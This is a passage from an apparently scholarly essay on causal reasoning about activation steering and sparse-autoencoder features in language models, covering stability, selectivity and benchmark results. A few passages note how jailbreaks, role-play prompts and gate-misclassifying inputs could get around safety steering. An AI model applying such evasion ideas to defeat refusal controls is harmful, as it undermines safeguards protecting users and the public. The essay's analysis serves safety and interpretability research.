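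In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very complicated. But they deny that every such claim explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should help us predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by using B₁ and B₂, the child should also be able to compare arrows after learning to tell up from down. An artificial map that fits only the original examples gives us no reason to expect such generalisation. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps did help predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

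This seems the right standard for explanation, but it is demanding. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* already reports IIA scores on inputs not used to find the map, so the new inputs must be of a different kind. Several explanations might also pass such a test, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the system and the task, so the standard may narrow the choice of grain without settling it.

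### Ambiguous interventions on coarse variables

We can usually set a coarse variable in more than one way. In the example with two neurons, we can make the sum equal to 2 by setting the neurons to (2, 0) or to (1, 1). The model refuses in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter if E is whether it refuses. But if the second neuron also made the model apologize, the two interventions would affect its tone differently.

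Suppose a company wants to know what would happen if it made its model more honest. Its researchers could add a vector that makes the model admit uncertainty, but this could also make it hedge about things it knows. They could weaken a direction associated with flattery, which could make the model needlessly harsh, or train it to volunteer information, which could make it reveal a user's secrets. Each of these changes might improve the model's score on a test of honesty, but their other effects differ, so the company's question has no single answer until someone specifies how to make the model more honest.

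*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a related difficulty in testing causal claims. In its example, Sofia believes that A causes B, not the reverse, so she predicts that an intervention on B will leave A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A has changed too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries something else and A stays the same, she accepts this as a proper intervention on B and concludes that she was right. But if she counts an action as an intervention on B only when it leaves A unchanged, no experiment could prove her wrong.

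Jørgensen and colleagues list several desirable requirements for a rule that decides which actions count as which interventions, and prove that any rule meeting all of them is circular in this way. They then discuss five rules that are not circular, each with disadvantages.

They don't discuss steering, but the same thing could happen there. Suppose a researcher claims that honesty has no effect on politeness, and a vector then makes a model both more honest and ruder. The researcher could reply that the vector must have changed politeness separately. This might well be true, since vectors often represent more than their names suggest. But if the researcher can always give this reply, the claim isn't testable.

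To avoid this, researchers can specify in advance which interventions count, for example a particular vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 0 to 2. This makes the claim testable but limits it to that vector. To support a claim about honesty in general, they would need to raise honesty in several independent ways and find that politeness stays the same each time. If the results differ, honesty is too coarse a variable to explain politeness, even if it explains something else well.

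### Does it matter which attention heads we steer?

Someone who wants to steer a model also has to choose how much of it to change. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested whether selecting particular attention heads helps. They used three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making the model refuse, criticize instead of flatter, or answer in verse.

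For each task, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word or so, such as requests for instructions to plant a flower and to plant a bomb. They recorded the model's full reply to each. Then they used activation patching to carry one head's output over from the second prompt to the first, and calculated

score = log P(second reply) − log P(first reply)

A high score means that this head alone strongly shifts the model from the first reply towards the second. Because the score uses whole replies, it can detect a property such as verse that no single token reveals. The researchers ranked all the heads by average score and steered only the highest-ranking ones.

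They compared this ranking with four others. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of the same score. Knockouts set a head's output to zero instead of replacing it. Linear probes rank heads by how well a classifier can recognize the concept from each head's output. The last ranking was random. They tried each ranking with three steering methods, ten steering coefficients and twelve shares of heads, from 1% to 100%. Another model judged the replies, and steering counted as successful only if the reply clearly showed the intended behaviour and was fluent and relevant.

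| How the researchers ranked the heads | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Linear probes | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Knockouts | 26% |

These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and task.

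The advantage of patching over probes suggests that the heads carrying information about a concept are not always the best ones for changing behaviour. The low score for knockouts suggests the same about the heads a model depends on. But patching wasn't always better than probes. For verse in the Qwen model, one steering method succeeded 45% of the time with heads ranked by probes and only 20% with heads ranked by patching.

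The results were weaker on prompts from other datasets. Success rates were 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse, and 10% to 30% for reducing flattery. Flattery had seemed the easiest behaviour to change on the original prompts, where steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time.

For some models and tasks, steering all the heads at once worked as well as steering a selection, so naming particular heads added a detail that made no difference to whether steering succeeded. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect the selection to matter more for ambitious goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they haven't tested this.

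## Stability: whether the effect survives a change of circumstances

Stability is the degree to which an effect continues to depend on its cause when circumstances change. The attention heads that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues selected worked less well on prompts from other datasets, although the model, the heads and the vectors were the same.

*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) discusses two examples from Lewis. In the first, someone kills a person by shooting them through the heart at point-blank range. The shot would also have been fatal on another day or in another town, and only something remarkable could have prevented the death, such as a surgeon standing by with an artificial heart. In the second, Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation. The candidate gets the job, the runner-up takes a job elsewhere, and both marry people they would otherwise never have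 met. Much later, a descendant of one of these couples dies. The death depends on the letter, because this person would never have existed without it. But the person would also never have existed if a great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier.

Both the shot and the letter pass the minimal test for a cause. Woodward calls the shot's relationship to its effect insensitive and the letter's sensitive, and he later used "stable" to mean much the same as "insensitive". Whether C causes E at all is a yes-or-no question, as *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* points out, but stability comes in degrees.

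The letter example involves two conditional claims. "If Lewis writes the letter, this person will die" stops being true under many small changes. "If he doesn't write it, this person won't die" is much more secure, because without the letter the person almost certainly never exists. Woodward argues that the first kind of claim matters more to whether we regard a causal relationship as sensitive. This seems reasonable for steering too. Someone who wants a model to refuse harmful requests needs "if we add the vector, it refuses" to hold for many prompts. If the model would have refused some of them anyway, "if we don't add the vector, it doesn't refuse" is false for those prompts, but this does no harm.

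Stability concerns changes in the background, not in the cause. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment with personas, for instance, the S-shaped response to α shows how far the relationship holds for different values of the cause. To test stability, we would keep α at 1 and change something else, such as the language of the prompt. Woodward has used the word "invariance" for both, and *Invariance* describes a third kind, in which C continues to cause E when C becomes more or less common. A vector has this kind of invariance if it works equally well whether a company adds it to 1% of conversations or to 90%.

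### Which circumstances count

Almost every causal relationship fails under some circumstances, so a claim that one is stable is incomplete unless it states the range of circumstances in which the relationship holds. Woodward gives the example of a genotype that produces a trait only if the average temperature is between 15 and 18 °C in the first week of prenatal development. This relationship is very sensitive if temperatures outside this range are common where the organism lives, but less so if they are rare.

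Frequency isn't the only thing that matters. Woodward mentions several other considerations:

- **Distance from the actual case.** A driver skids on ice at 60 miles per hour and stops just short of a ditch. What would have happened at 55 is more relevant than what would have happened at 30.
- **Removing or adding something.** Suppose Billy has promised to break a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, and he breaks the bottle. Her scratching seems a sensitive cause because it would have had no effect without the promise. But if Suzy breaks the bottle with a rock, we don't call her throw a sensitive cause just because a steel barrier could have stopped the rock.
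- **The subject.** Economists expect their generalisations to survive changes in prices or in what people know. They don't mind if brain surgery on everyone in the market would disrupt them.

The second of these habits is a poor guide to the safety of language models. It would lead us to ignore jailbreaks, which usually add text to a prompt, just as we ignore the extra obstacle of the steel barrier. But people who want to misuse a model look for such additions and share the ones that work.

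Moral values also influence which circumstances we consider. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, describes Samantha, who lives in a racist society that denies education to people with dark skin. Her genes give her dark skin, so she never learns to read. Changing her genes would change whether she can read, but most people would hesitate to say that her genes caused her illiteracy. Knobe thinks this is because they imagine a society without racism, where the connection would disappear. They do so even if they think such a society is extremely unlikely, because it would be much better.

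In his reply, Woodward accepts that values affect which changes we pay attention to. But whether the relationship would survive a given change doesn't depend on anyone's values. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a vector is stable enough and still agree about the facts, if they name the circumstances. The claim that a vector increases refusals is easier for others to test if it specifies, for example, English requests, conversations of up to ten turns, and a particular version of the model.

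### Measuring stability in bits

Suppose a researcher switches steering on for half of the prompts and off for the rest, and prompts come in two equally common formats, A and B. E is whether the behaviour occurs, and B in the formulas below is the background variable, here the format. The conditional mutual information is the average of the mutual information within each format:

I(E;Ĉ|B) = Σ p(b) I(E;Ĉ | B = b)

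The conditional value measures how much we learn about the behaviour from the steering setting when we already know the format. The pooled value, I(E;Ĉ), measures how much we learn when we mix the two formats and ignore which is which. The table compares the two values, in bits, for five invented cases.

| Case | Format A, steering off → on | Format B, steering off → on | I(E;Ĉ\|B) | I(E;Ĉ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
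| Steering works in both formats | never → always | never → always | 1 | 1 |
| It works in A, and the behaviour never occurs in B | never → always | never → never | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| It works in A, and the behaviour always occurs in B | never → always | always → always | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| It works in A and reverses in B | never → always | always → never | 1 | 0 |
| It has no effect in either format | never → never | always → always | 0 | 0 |

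In the second case, steering provides 1 bit in format A and none in B, so the conditional value is 0.5 bits. Across both formats, the behaviour occurs in a quarter of cases, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. No uncertainty remains when steering is off, because the behaviour never occurs, but 1 bit remains when it is on, because the behaviour then occurs half of the time. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the pooled value is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

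Neither the conditional value nor the pooled value is enough on its own to detect a reversal. The conditional value is 1 bit both when steering works everywhere and when it has opposite effects in the two formats, because mutual information measures how well we can predict the behaviour, not the direction in which it changes. The pooled value is zero when the effect reverses between formats, because the two effects cancel out, but it is also zero when steering does nothing. A conditional value of 1 bit and a pooled value of zero together show that something is wrong. If the researcher decides when to steer without regard to the format, the conditional value can't be lower than the pooled one, and a gap between them means that the format matters.

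However, both numbers also fail to distinguish the second case from the third. For a researcher who wants the behaviour, these are very different. The steered model never shows it in format B in the second case and always shows it in the third. It is therefore best to report the effect for each format separately, with its sign:

effect in b = P(E | steering on, b) − P(E | steering off, b)

The effect is +1 in format A and −1 in format B when steering reverses between them. We can tell from the starting rates whether an effect of zero means the behaviour never occurs or always occurs.

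The pooled value can look fairly high even when the effect reverses completely between formats. In the fourth case, it is 0.53 bits if 90% of prompts are in format A, although steering does the opposite of what the researcher wants in the other 10%.

In *Interactive Causes and Causal Selection*, Frühstückl gives names to two of these patterns. An enabling factor determines whether a cause has any effect, as oxygen does for a spark and format A does in the second case. A modifying factor changes the size or direction of the effect. Fertiliser, for example, can help or harm plants depending on the soil's acidity. His main example is giant bamboo, which has invaded forests in Japan. Cutting back the native trees may slow the bamboo's spread in cold areas and speed it up in warm ones. He argues that an explanation should mention modifying factors but may leave enabling factors in the background.

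Frühstückl also doubts that stability deserves its central place in discussions of causation. If an effect varies with temperature, we can learn a lot by finding out how, and treating the variation as a defect would discourage us from looking. This is convincing as advice about explanation, but for control, the variation is useful only if we know which conditions we are in and how the effect changes with them. A forester can measure the temperature before cutting down trees, whereas a company may not know which aspect of a prompt will reverse the effect of a vector.

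Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, define stability differently. They start with a description that includes the background variable, remove that variable, and measure how much information about the effect is lost. The less we lose, the more stable the relationship. With ordinary mutual information, the loss would be

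I(E;Ĉ,B) − I(E;Ĉ) = I(E;B|Ĉ)

Their own formula weights the outcomes differently but follows the same idea.

To test whether people care about this loss of information, they told each of 450 participants about an imaginary mushroom, insect or rock. In one description, 70% of mushrooms called Drol had bumpy stems when grown in mineral-rich soil and watered with fresh water. With salt water, 70%, 85% or 98% did, depending on the participant's group. Participants then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary of the results. They rated simple claims, such as that mineral-rich soil causes bumpy stems, about as highly as more detailed ones when leaving out the background condition lost little information, and lower when it lost a lot. Leaving out detail about the cause itself, such as how much sodium the soil contains, affects proportionality instead of stability, but the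 ratings followed a similar pattern.

This measure treats both properties in the same way, but it also includes the format's own effect on the behaviour, which isn't instability. Suppose steering raises the rate of a behaviour from 10% to 60% in format A and from 40% to 90% in format B. The effect is 50 percentage points in both, so it is perfectly stable by the usual standard. But the loss is about 0.09 bits, because the behaviour is more common in format B with or without steering. In the last row of the table, the loss is a full bit even though steering has no effect. The measure shows whether we can leave the format out of our description, which isn't the same as whether steering has the same effect in every format.

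### Why steering works for some prompts and not others

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) examines how stable steering vectors are, using multiple-choice questions that each test for a particular trait. For example, one question tests whether the model prefers immediate rewards by offering it ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week.

We can express steerability on a single question as a slope, the amount by which the log-odds of the intended answer rise when α increases by 1. Suppose that at α = −1, 0 and 1 the log-odds are −2, −1 and 0 for one question, and 1, 0.5 and 0 for another. The slopes are 1 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so the vector has the intended effect on average even though it makes the intended answer to the second question less likely.

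*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* summarises work by Tan and colleagues, who found that steerability varied greatly between questions. A significant share of the questions were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector produced the opposite of the intended change. Part of the reason was that the models favoured particular answers, such as A over B or "yes" over "no", even though the training examples were balanced. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models they tested, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat. This suggests that the problem depends more on the behaviour, or on the questions used to test it, than on the model.

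The researchers then added instructions to the prompts that either encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The steering vectors consistently had smaller effects on these prompts than on the original ones. They carried over best when the model already showed the intended behaviour without steering.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun investigated why some behaviours are harder to steer than others. He used the same Llama model as Tan and colleagues and the same 36 sets of 1,000 questions. To compute a vector, he gave the model 250 questions twice each, once with the answer that shows the behaviour filled in and once with the other answer. He recorded the activations at the answer letter in layer 13 of 32 and averaged the differences between the two versions. He then added the vector with α = 1 while the model answered questions he had not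 used to compute it.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable the vector would be. One, as we have seen, was how closely the individual differences matched the direction of their average. The other was how well the vector's direction separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. A standard measure of separation, which Braun included, is the discriminability index:

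d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / s

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two sets along the vector's direction, and s is their typical spread. If the positions follow a bell curve, the averages are four units apart and the spread is one, then d′ is 4 and only about 2% of each set lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the spread is four instead, d′ is 1 and about 31% lies on the wrong side. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose two sets were better separated.

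A steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, so it works best if every prompt needs roughly the same change. Suppose the difference between the two answers is (4, 1) for half of the prompts and (−2, 1) for the other half. The steering vector is the average, (1, 1). Its cosine with the first difference is about 0.86, so it moves those activations roughly in the right direction. Its cosine with the second is about −0.32, so it moves those slightly the wrong way. Changing α can't solve this, because a negative α would help the second half and harm the first. If these directions matter for the answer, the vector has opposite effects on the two halves.

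Braun concludes that the usual steering vector is often too simple. It approximates the change a behaviour requires with a single constant, but the model may represent the behaviour non-linearly. Changing the prompts used to find the vector didn't remove the problem, which supports his conclusion. The vectors from the seven types of training prompt mentioned earlier pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others.

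He mentions other possible explanations. The right strength may vary between prompts, so that the same α is too weak for some and too strong for others. Or the direction that represents a behaviour may change with the topic or style. Adjusting α for each prompt might be enough in the first case, but in the second we would need a different vector for each kind of prompt.

The link between separation and steerability extends beyond the one model Braun studied. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that simple measures of separation are consistently correlated with steerability across several families of models, even after controlling for the main confounders. The paper compares three kinds of measure: how well individual examples align with the vector, how large the difference in means is relative to the spread, and the shape of the two clouds of activations.

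Researchers can compute such measures before steering anything, so the measures are useful for rejecting unpromising vectors, though less so for confirming good ones. Clear separation on the training prompts is evidence that the vector will work on similar prompts. The activations may be arranged differently on another kind of prompt, such as a long role-play, and researchers would have to compute the measure again there.

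### Transfer to other tasks, languages and settings

A vector's effect can survive one change of circumstances but not another. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested vectors that each represent a language and are meant to improve a model's performance in it. Their effect survived a change from mathematics to logic. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.6% without steering, 76.5% with vectors computed from MGSM itself, and 77.0% with vectors from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Vectors from MGSM also did as well on XNLI as vectors from XNLI itself.

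The effect depended on using the right language's vector. Average accuracy was 65.9% with each language's own vector, 63.6% with the vector for the language whose activations were most similar, and 62.1% with the vector for the least similar. Random vectors gave 62.4%. A language's own vector was the best or tied for best in only eight of the twelve languages. These differences are small, but they suggest that the vectors represent particular languages and don't just help by disturbing the model.

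Changing the language of the prompt can also affect a vector's side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 13 ways of making a model express a concept, before and after a change in the prompt's language. For most methods, the intended effect hardly changed. But after the change, 11 of the 13 did more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions, and 9 did more damage to its fluency. The table shows four of the methods, including ordinary prompting and LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Each cell gives the result before and after the change.

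| Method | Gain in the intended concept | Loss in following instructions | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.34 |

The first three methods lose their selectivity after the change, much as in Goyal and Daumé's tests with adversarial requests. A researcher who checked only whether the concept still appeared would miss this and conclude that the methods transfer perfectly. With S-PSR, by contrast, both the intended effect and the side effects became weaker. Activation steering tended to retain less of its performance across languages than prompting did, though this varied considerably between methods and models.

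Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. A vector developed in ordinary chat may have a weaker effect on an agent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues that a single ratio between the two effects can't show whether the vector has lost potency or efficacy. In pharmacology, potency is how small a dose is enough for a given effect, and efficacy is the largest effect that any dose can achieve. Suppose that at α = 1 a vector has half as much effect on an agent as in chat. A larger α would restore the effect if the vector has lost potency, but if it has lost efficacy, no α would, and raising it would only add side effects.

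A steering vector's effect may depend on how many tokens the model writes, because the usual procedure adds the vector again for each one. Braun cites work by Brumley and colleagues in which one kind of steering vector made text less fluent when they applied it over several steps. A test of only the first token of an answer would miss this.

The model is also part of the background. Panickssery and colleagues found that even within one model, a vector loses much of its effect if we add it at a layer far from the one where we computed it. Fine-tuning can also change what steering does, as it did in the stereotype experiment in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*. A vector's effect depends on what the surrounding layers do with it, so a company has to test its vectors again when it updates its model, even if they still have the right number of dimensions.

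### Is a good average enough?

Someone could object that this standard is too strict for a causal relationship. We approve medicines that don't help every patient if they do enough good on average. A company that serves millions of users might reasonably judge a steering vector the same way.

A few exceptions needn't undermine a causal claim. On one view of probabilistic causation, C causes E only if it raises the probability of E in every background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* describes John Dupré's counterexample, a very rare gene that makes smoking reduce its carriers' risk of lung cancer. If we discovered such a gene, we would still say that smoking causes lung cancer. Similarly, it would be unreasonable to reject a vector because it fails on one strange prompt.

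But an average can be high even for a very unstable relationship. In a numerical version of his example, Knobe supposes there is a 99% chance that the society is racist. If it is, Samantha's genes lower her chance of being able to read from 90% to 5%. If it isn't, they make no difference. The average effect is then about 84 percentage points, almost the same as in a society that is certain to be racist, and it doesn't show that the effect would disappear if the racism ended.

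Averages also depend on how common each circumstance is, which can change. Suppose a vector raises the share of harmful requests that a model refuses from 60% to 90%, except in role-plays, where it lowers the share from 60% to 40%. If 5% of harmful requests are role-plays, the average effect is an increase of 27.5 percentage points. But once people learn that role-plays work, they will use more of them. A successful prompt can spread to thousands of users in a day, unlike Dupré's gene, which patients can't spread to everyone else. If every harmful request becomes a role-play, the same vector lowers the refusal rate by 20 percentage points.

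Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) note in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that one cause may have a moderate effect in every part of a population, while another has a strong effect in some parts and none in others. The usual measures of causal strength average over the population, so they can give both causes the same score. Experiments suggest that people nevertheless prefer explanations that cite the more stable cause.

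An average is therefore adequate when the mix of circumstances is fixed and successes in some cases can make up for failures in others. This may be true of a vector that makes a model more polite. It is less plausible for a vector meant to prevent a rare but disastrous answer, because even many refusals don't make up for one answer that gives working instructions.

### Steering only where it works

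Another reply is that we can find out where a vector works and add it only there. Blanchard and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of stability, breadth and guidance, helps to assess this reply. A generalisation has more breadth if it holds in more circumstances. If a gene leads its carriers to go bungee-jumping, for example, "this gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping", because it also holds where nobody can afford to bungee-jump. A generalisation has more guidance if it specifies the circumstances it requires. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" excludes the other kind of cholesterol, which is mostly harmless, so it has more guidance than "high cholesterol causes heart disease" but no more breadth.

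Restricting a vector to certain prompts improves guidance but does not change breadth. In the second case of the table, steering works in format A, but the behaviour never occurs in B. Switching steering off in B avoids side effects there but does not produce the behaviour. If the effect instead reverses between formats, a researcher who knows the format can get the behaviour in both by steering in A and not in B.

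Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, applied a version of this idea to control a model's language and several aspects of its behaviour at the same time. They kept the steering directions fixed but trained gates to adjust the strength of each according to the model's current activation and the other directions in use. Across many languages, behaviours and models, the gates worked better than constant strengths and four other methods, including prompting, and preserved more of the model's general knowledge.

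These gates address one of Braun's explanations for unreliable steering, that different prompts need different strengths. They would help less if different prompts needed different directions, because the gates don't change the direction.

The proposal also makes stability depend partly on the gate. The gate has to detect where the vector works, and it learns this from the circumstances that researchers have tested. For a new kind of prompt, we therefore need to know whether the gate is still accurate as well as whether the vector still works. A gate that fails visibly, by referring doubtful requests to a human, may be acceptable. If a gate silently turns steering off, the model returns to its original behaviour, and anyone who wants that behaviour has a reason to look for prompts that the gate misclassifies.

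For some purposes we also can't choose where to steer. If a vector is meant to stop a model from helping with weapons, the requests on which it fails matter most, and predicting them is useful only if there is another way to deal with them. Tan and colleagues found that their vectors carried over best to prompts where the model already behaved as intended, so a rule to steer only where it works could mean steering mainly where there is little need for it.

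## Testing the claim that a learned feature controls a concept

SAE features are labeled after training, usually by another language model given the texts that activate them. A label such as "coffee" is therefore a hypothesis, and we need to know what it means before we can test it for range, selectivity and stability.

### Three meanings of "this is the coffee feature"

The sentence could mean any of the following:

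1. **The feature is active when coffee is present.** To support this, we need its activations on texts about coffee and on other texts, including some that are easy to confuse with them.
2. **Changing the feature changes what the model writes about coffee.** This requires an intervention that has more effect than a suitable control.
3. **The model uses the feature for coffee in its ordinary computation.** Here the feature's value on ordinary text must depend on whether coffee is relevant, and undoing that difference must change the output.

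Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, require the first two before they call a feature interpretable. The third is a separate claim, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) shows. The paper examines how the small model Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the next verb should be plural to agree with "dogs", although "cat" is closer.

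Some features were active on plural nouns, but changing them had no effect on the verb, so they met only the first condition. Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers set it by hand at the end of such prompts. In ordinary runs, however, its value depended on whether the nearer noun, "cat", was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with "dogs".

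For a better test of the third claim, Solinsky and Pakhomov used pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They gave a feature in the plural sentence the value it has in the singular one and calculated

strength = (B after the swap − B in the plural sentence) / (B in the singular sentence − B in the plural sentence)

where B measures how much the model prefers singular verbs, based on 367 pairs of verb forms. If B is 2 for the singular sentence, −1 for the plural one and 0.5 after the swap, the strength is 0.5, so this one feature accounts for half of the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main plural feature scored 0.46, 0.33 and 0.88 on three kinds of sentence. Because the swap uses only values that occur in ordinary text, it tells us more about the model's own computation than a large push would.

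Joshi and colleagues argue that confusing claims like these is a common reason findings fail to generalise. Their earlier example of refusal covered the first two rungs of Pearl's ladder of causal questions, correlation and intervention. The third rung concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher rung. An automatic label belongs on the lowest rung because it only predicts when a feature will be active on new text. Joshi and colleagues add that such labels can score well even on random structure.

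They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which rival hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if a researcher tests a coffee feature only on prompts about breakfast, the results might fit both "this feature promotes coffee" and "this feature promotes breakfast drinks", but the two hypotheses imply different results for a prompt about Brazilian plantations. If the second is true, a researcher who reported the first will find that the result doesn't generalise.

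Joshi and colleagues also consider most claims on the highest rung unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because we can run a model again on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But their warning does apply to claims about concepts. The second run shows what the model would have written if the activation had been different. We can't infer from this what it would have written if coffee had played no part unless we already know that the activation stands for coffee.

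### Range: does more of the feature mean more coffee?

Ronge and colleagues studied a feature in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". Their results supported the first claim. When they sorted sentences into four groups by how closely they related to coffee, the feature's activation rose with each more closely related group. The feature also responded to coffee in German and Japanese.

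Steering with the feature also changed the model's answers. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and with a coefficient of 2 it chose coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts. Steering can therefore add or remove coffee, but each direction was tested at only one strength and on a different prompt, so we can't tell whether the effect grows gradually with the coefficient or appears abruptly at some threshold.

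A tennis feature in the same model shows why intermediate strengths matter. At a coefficient of 1, the model named soccer instead of baseball as its favourite sport and didn't mention tennis. At 2, it discussed tennis and then other sports. A coefficient of 1 therefore had no effect if E is whether the model mentions tennis, but it did if E is which sport the model names as its favourite, though not the effect the feature's label suggests.

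To measure range properly, a researcher should try many steering strengths on the same prompts and grade how much of the concept appears in the replies. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 strengths at two layers in each model. As strength increased, the concept's prominence rose and then fell at the earlier layer, but rose fairly steadily at the later one. At every layer, stronger steering made the replies less relevant to the user's instruction.

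Comparing ranges between methods also requires a common unit. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, divide the size of the change by the size of the original activation:

edit size = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the activation before the intervention and h′ the activation after it. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic's name appeared in the model's output. As the edit grew, the success rate rose and then levelled off, and SAE features needed much larger edits than the best methods did. In one example, an edit size of 0.9 along a yoga feature made Gemma 2 2B continue a prompt about wildlife with a yoga class in a tree. At 1.2, on another prompt, the model kept repeating the same few words.

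### How SAE features compare with simpler methods

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench, tests the first two claims separately. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for two Gemma models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. For each concept they prepared 144 training texts, half of which contained it. They also made a harder test set, which included texts that use a related word in a different sense.

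They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another model rated the concept's presence, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency of each reply from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

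A reply with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a reply with a zero in any category scores zero. To score well, a method has to add the concept without ruining the answer, so the score partly tests selectivity. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on five instructions and evaluated it on five others.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
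| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| Rank-1 representation fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by activation | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features performed poorly at both detecting and steering concepts when Wu and colleagues chose them by label. Bad labels could explain this if better features were available. Wu and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by instead choosing the feature whose activation best separated the training texts. Detection improved greatly, so the dictionary often did contain a feature that tracked the concept better than the labelled one, but steering became slightly worse. The contrast was even clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering.

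This result doesn't refute every version of the reply. Choosing a feature by when it is active is a sensible way to find one that satisfies the first claim, but to find one that satisfies the second, we should choose by effects on the output. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs may tend to represent the tokens a model has already read rather than the ones it is about to write. A fairer test would be to steer with several candidate features on one set of prompts, keep the most effective one, and evaluate it on another set. Wu and colleagues used this procedure to choose the steering strength, but not the feature.

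Bhalla and colleagues ran a simpler test on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics such as coffee, chess and snow. They measured both the success of the interventions and the coherence of the output. Another model rated coherence, and they checked a sample of its ratings against human judgments. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked best. The next best methods were two "lenses", which translate activations into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. About 50% to 60% of interventions with the lenses succeeded while coherence stayed close to normal. SAE features, probes and steering vectors offered a worse trade-off between success and coherence.

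The lenses had an advantage because they act directly on word scores and the test counted words. It is less clear that they would help with a concept like flattery, which has no characteristic vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues also tried French, but they couldn't use the simpler lens for it.

### Would another direction have done the same?

Comparing SAE features with prompting is a good way to judge whether they are useful, but it doesn't show whether a feature works because it represents coffee. Testing that requires a control that resembles the intervention in every relevant way but has nothing to do with coffee. The control shows whether the intended effect depends on the feature's supposed content. Selectivity concerns the other effects of changing the feature, but it is closely related, because an intervention that disturbs the model in many ways may produce the intended effect by accident.

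Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gives the comparison as

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Here I_C is the intervention on the supposed concept, I₀ is the matched control, and Δ is the change in the output. If steering with a coffee feature raises the share of replies that mention coffee by 40 percentage points and the control raises it by 30, only the 10-point difference supports the label.

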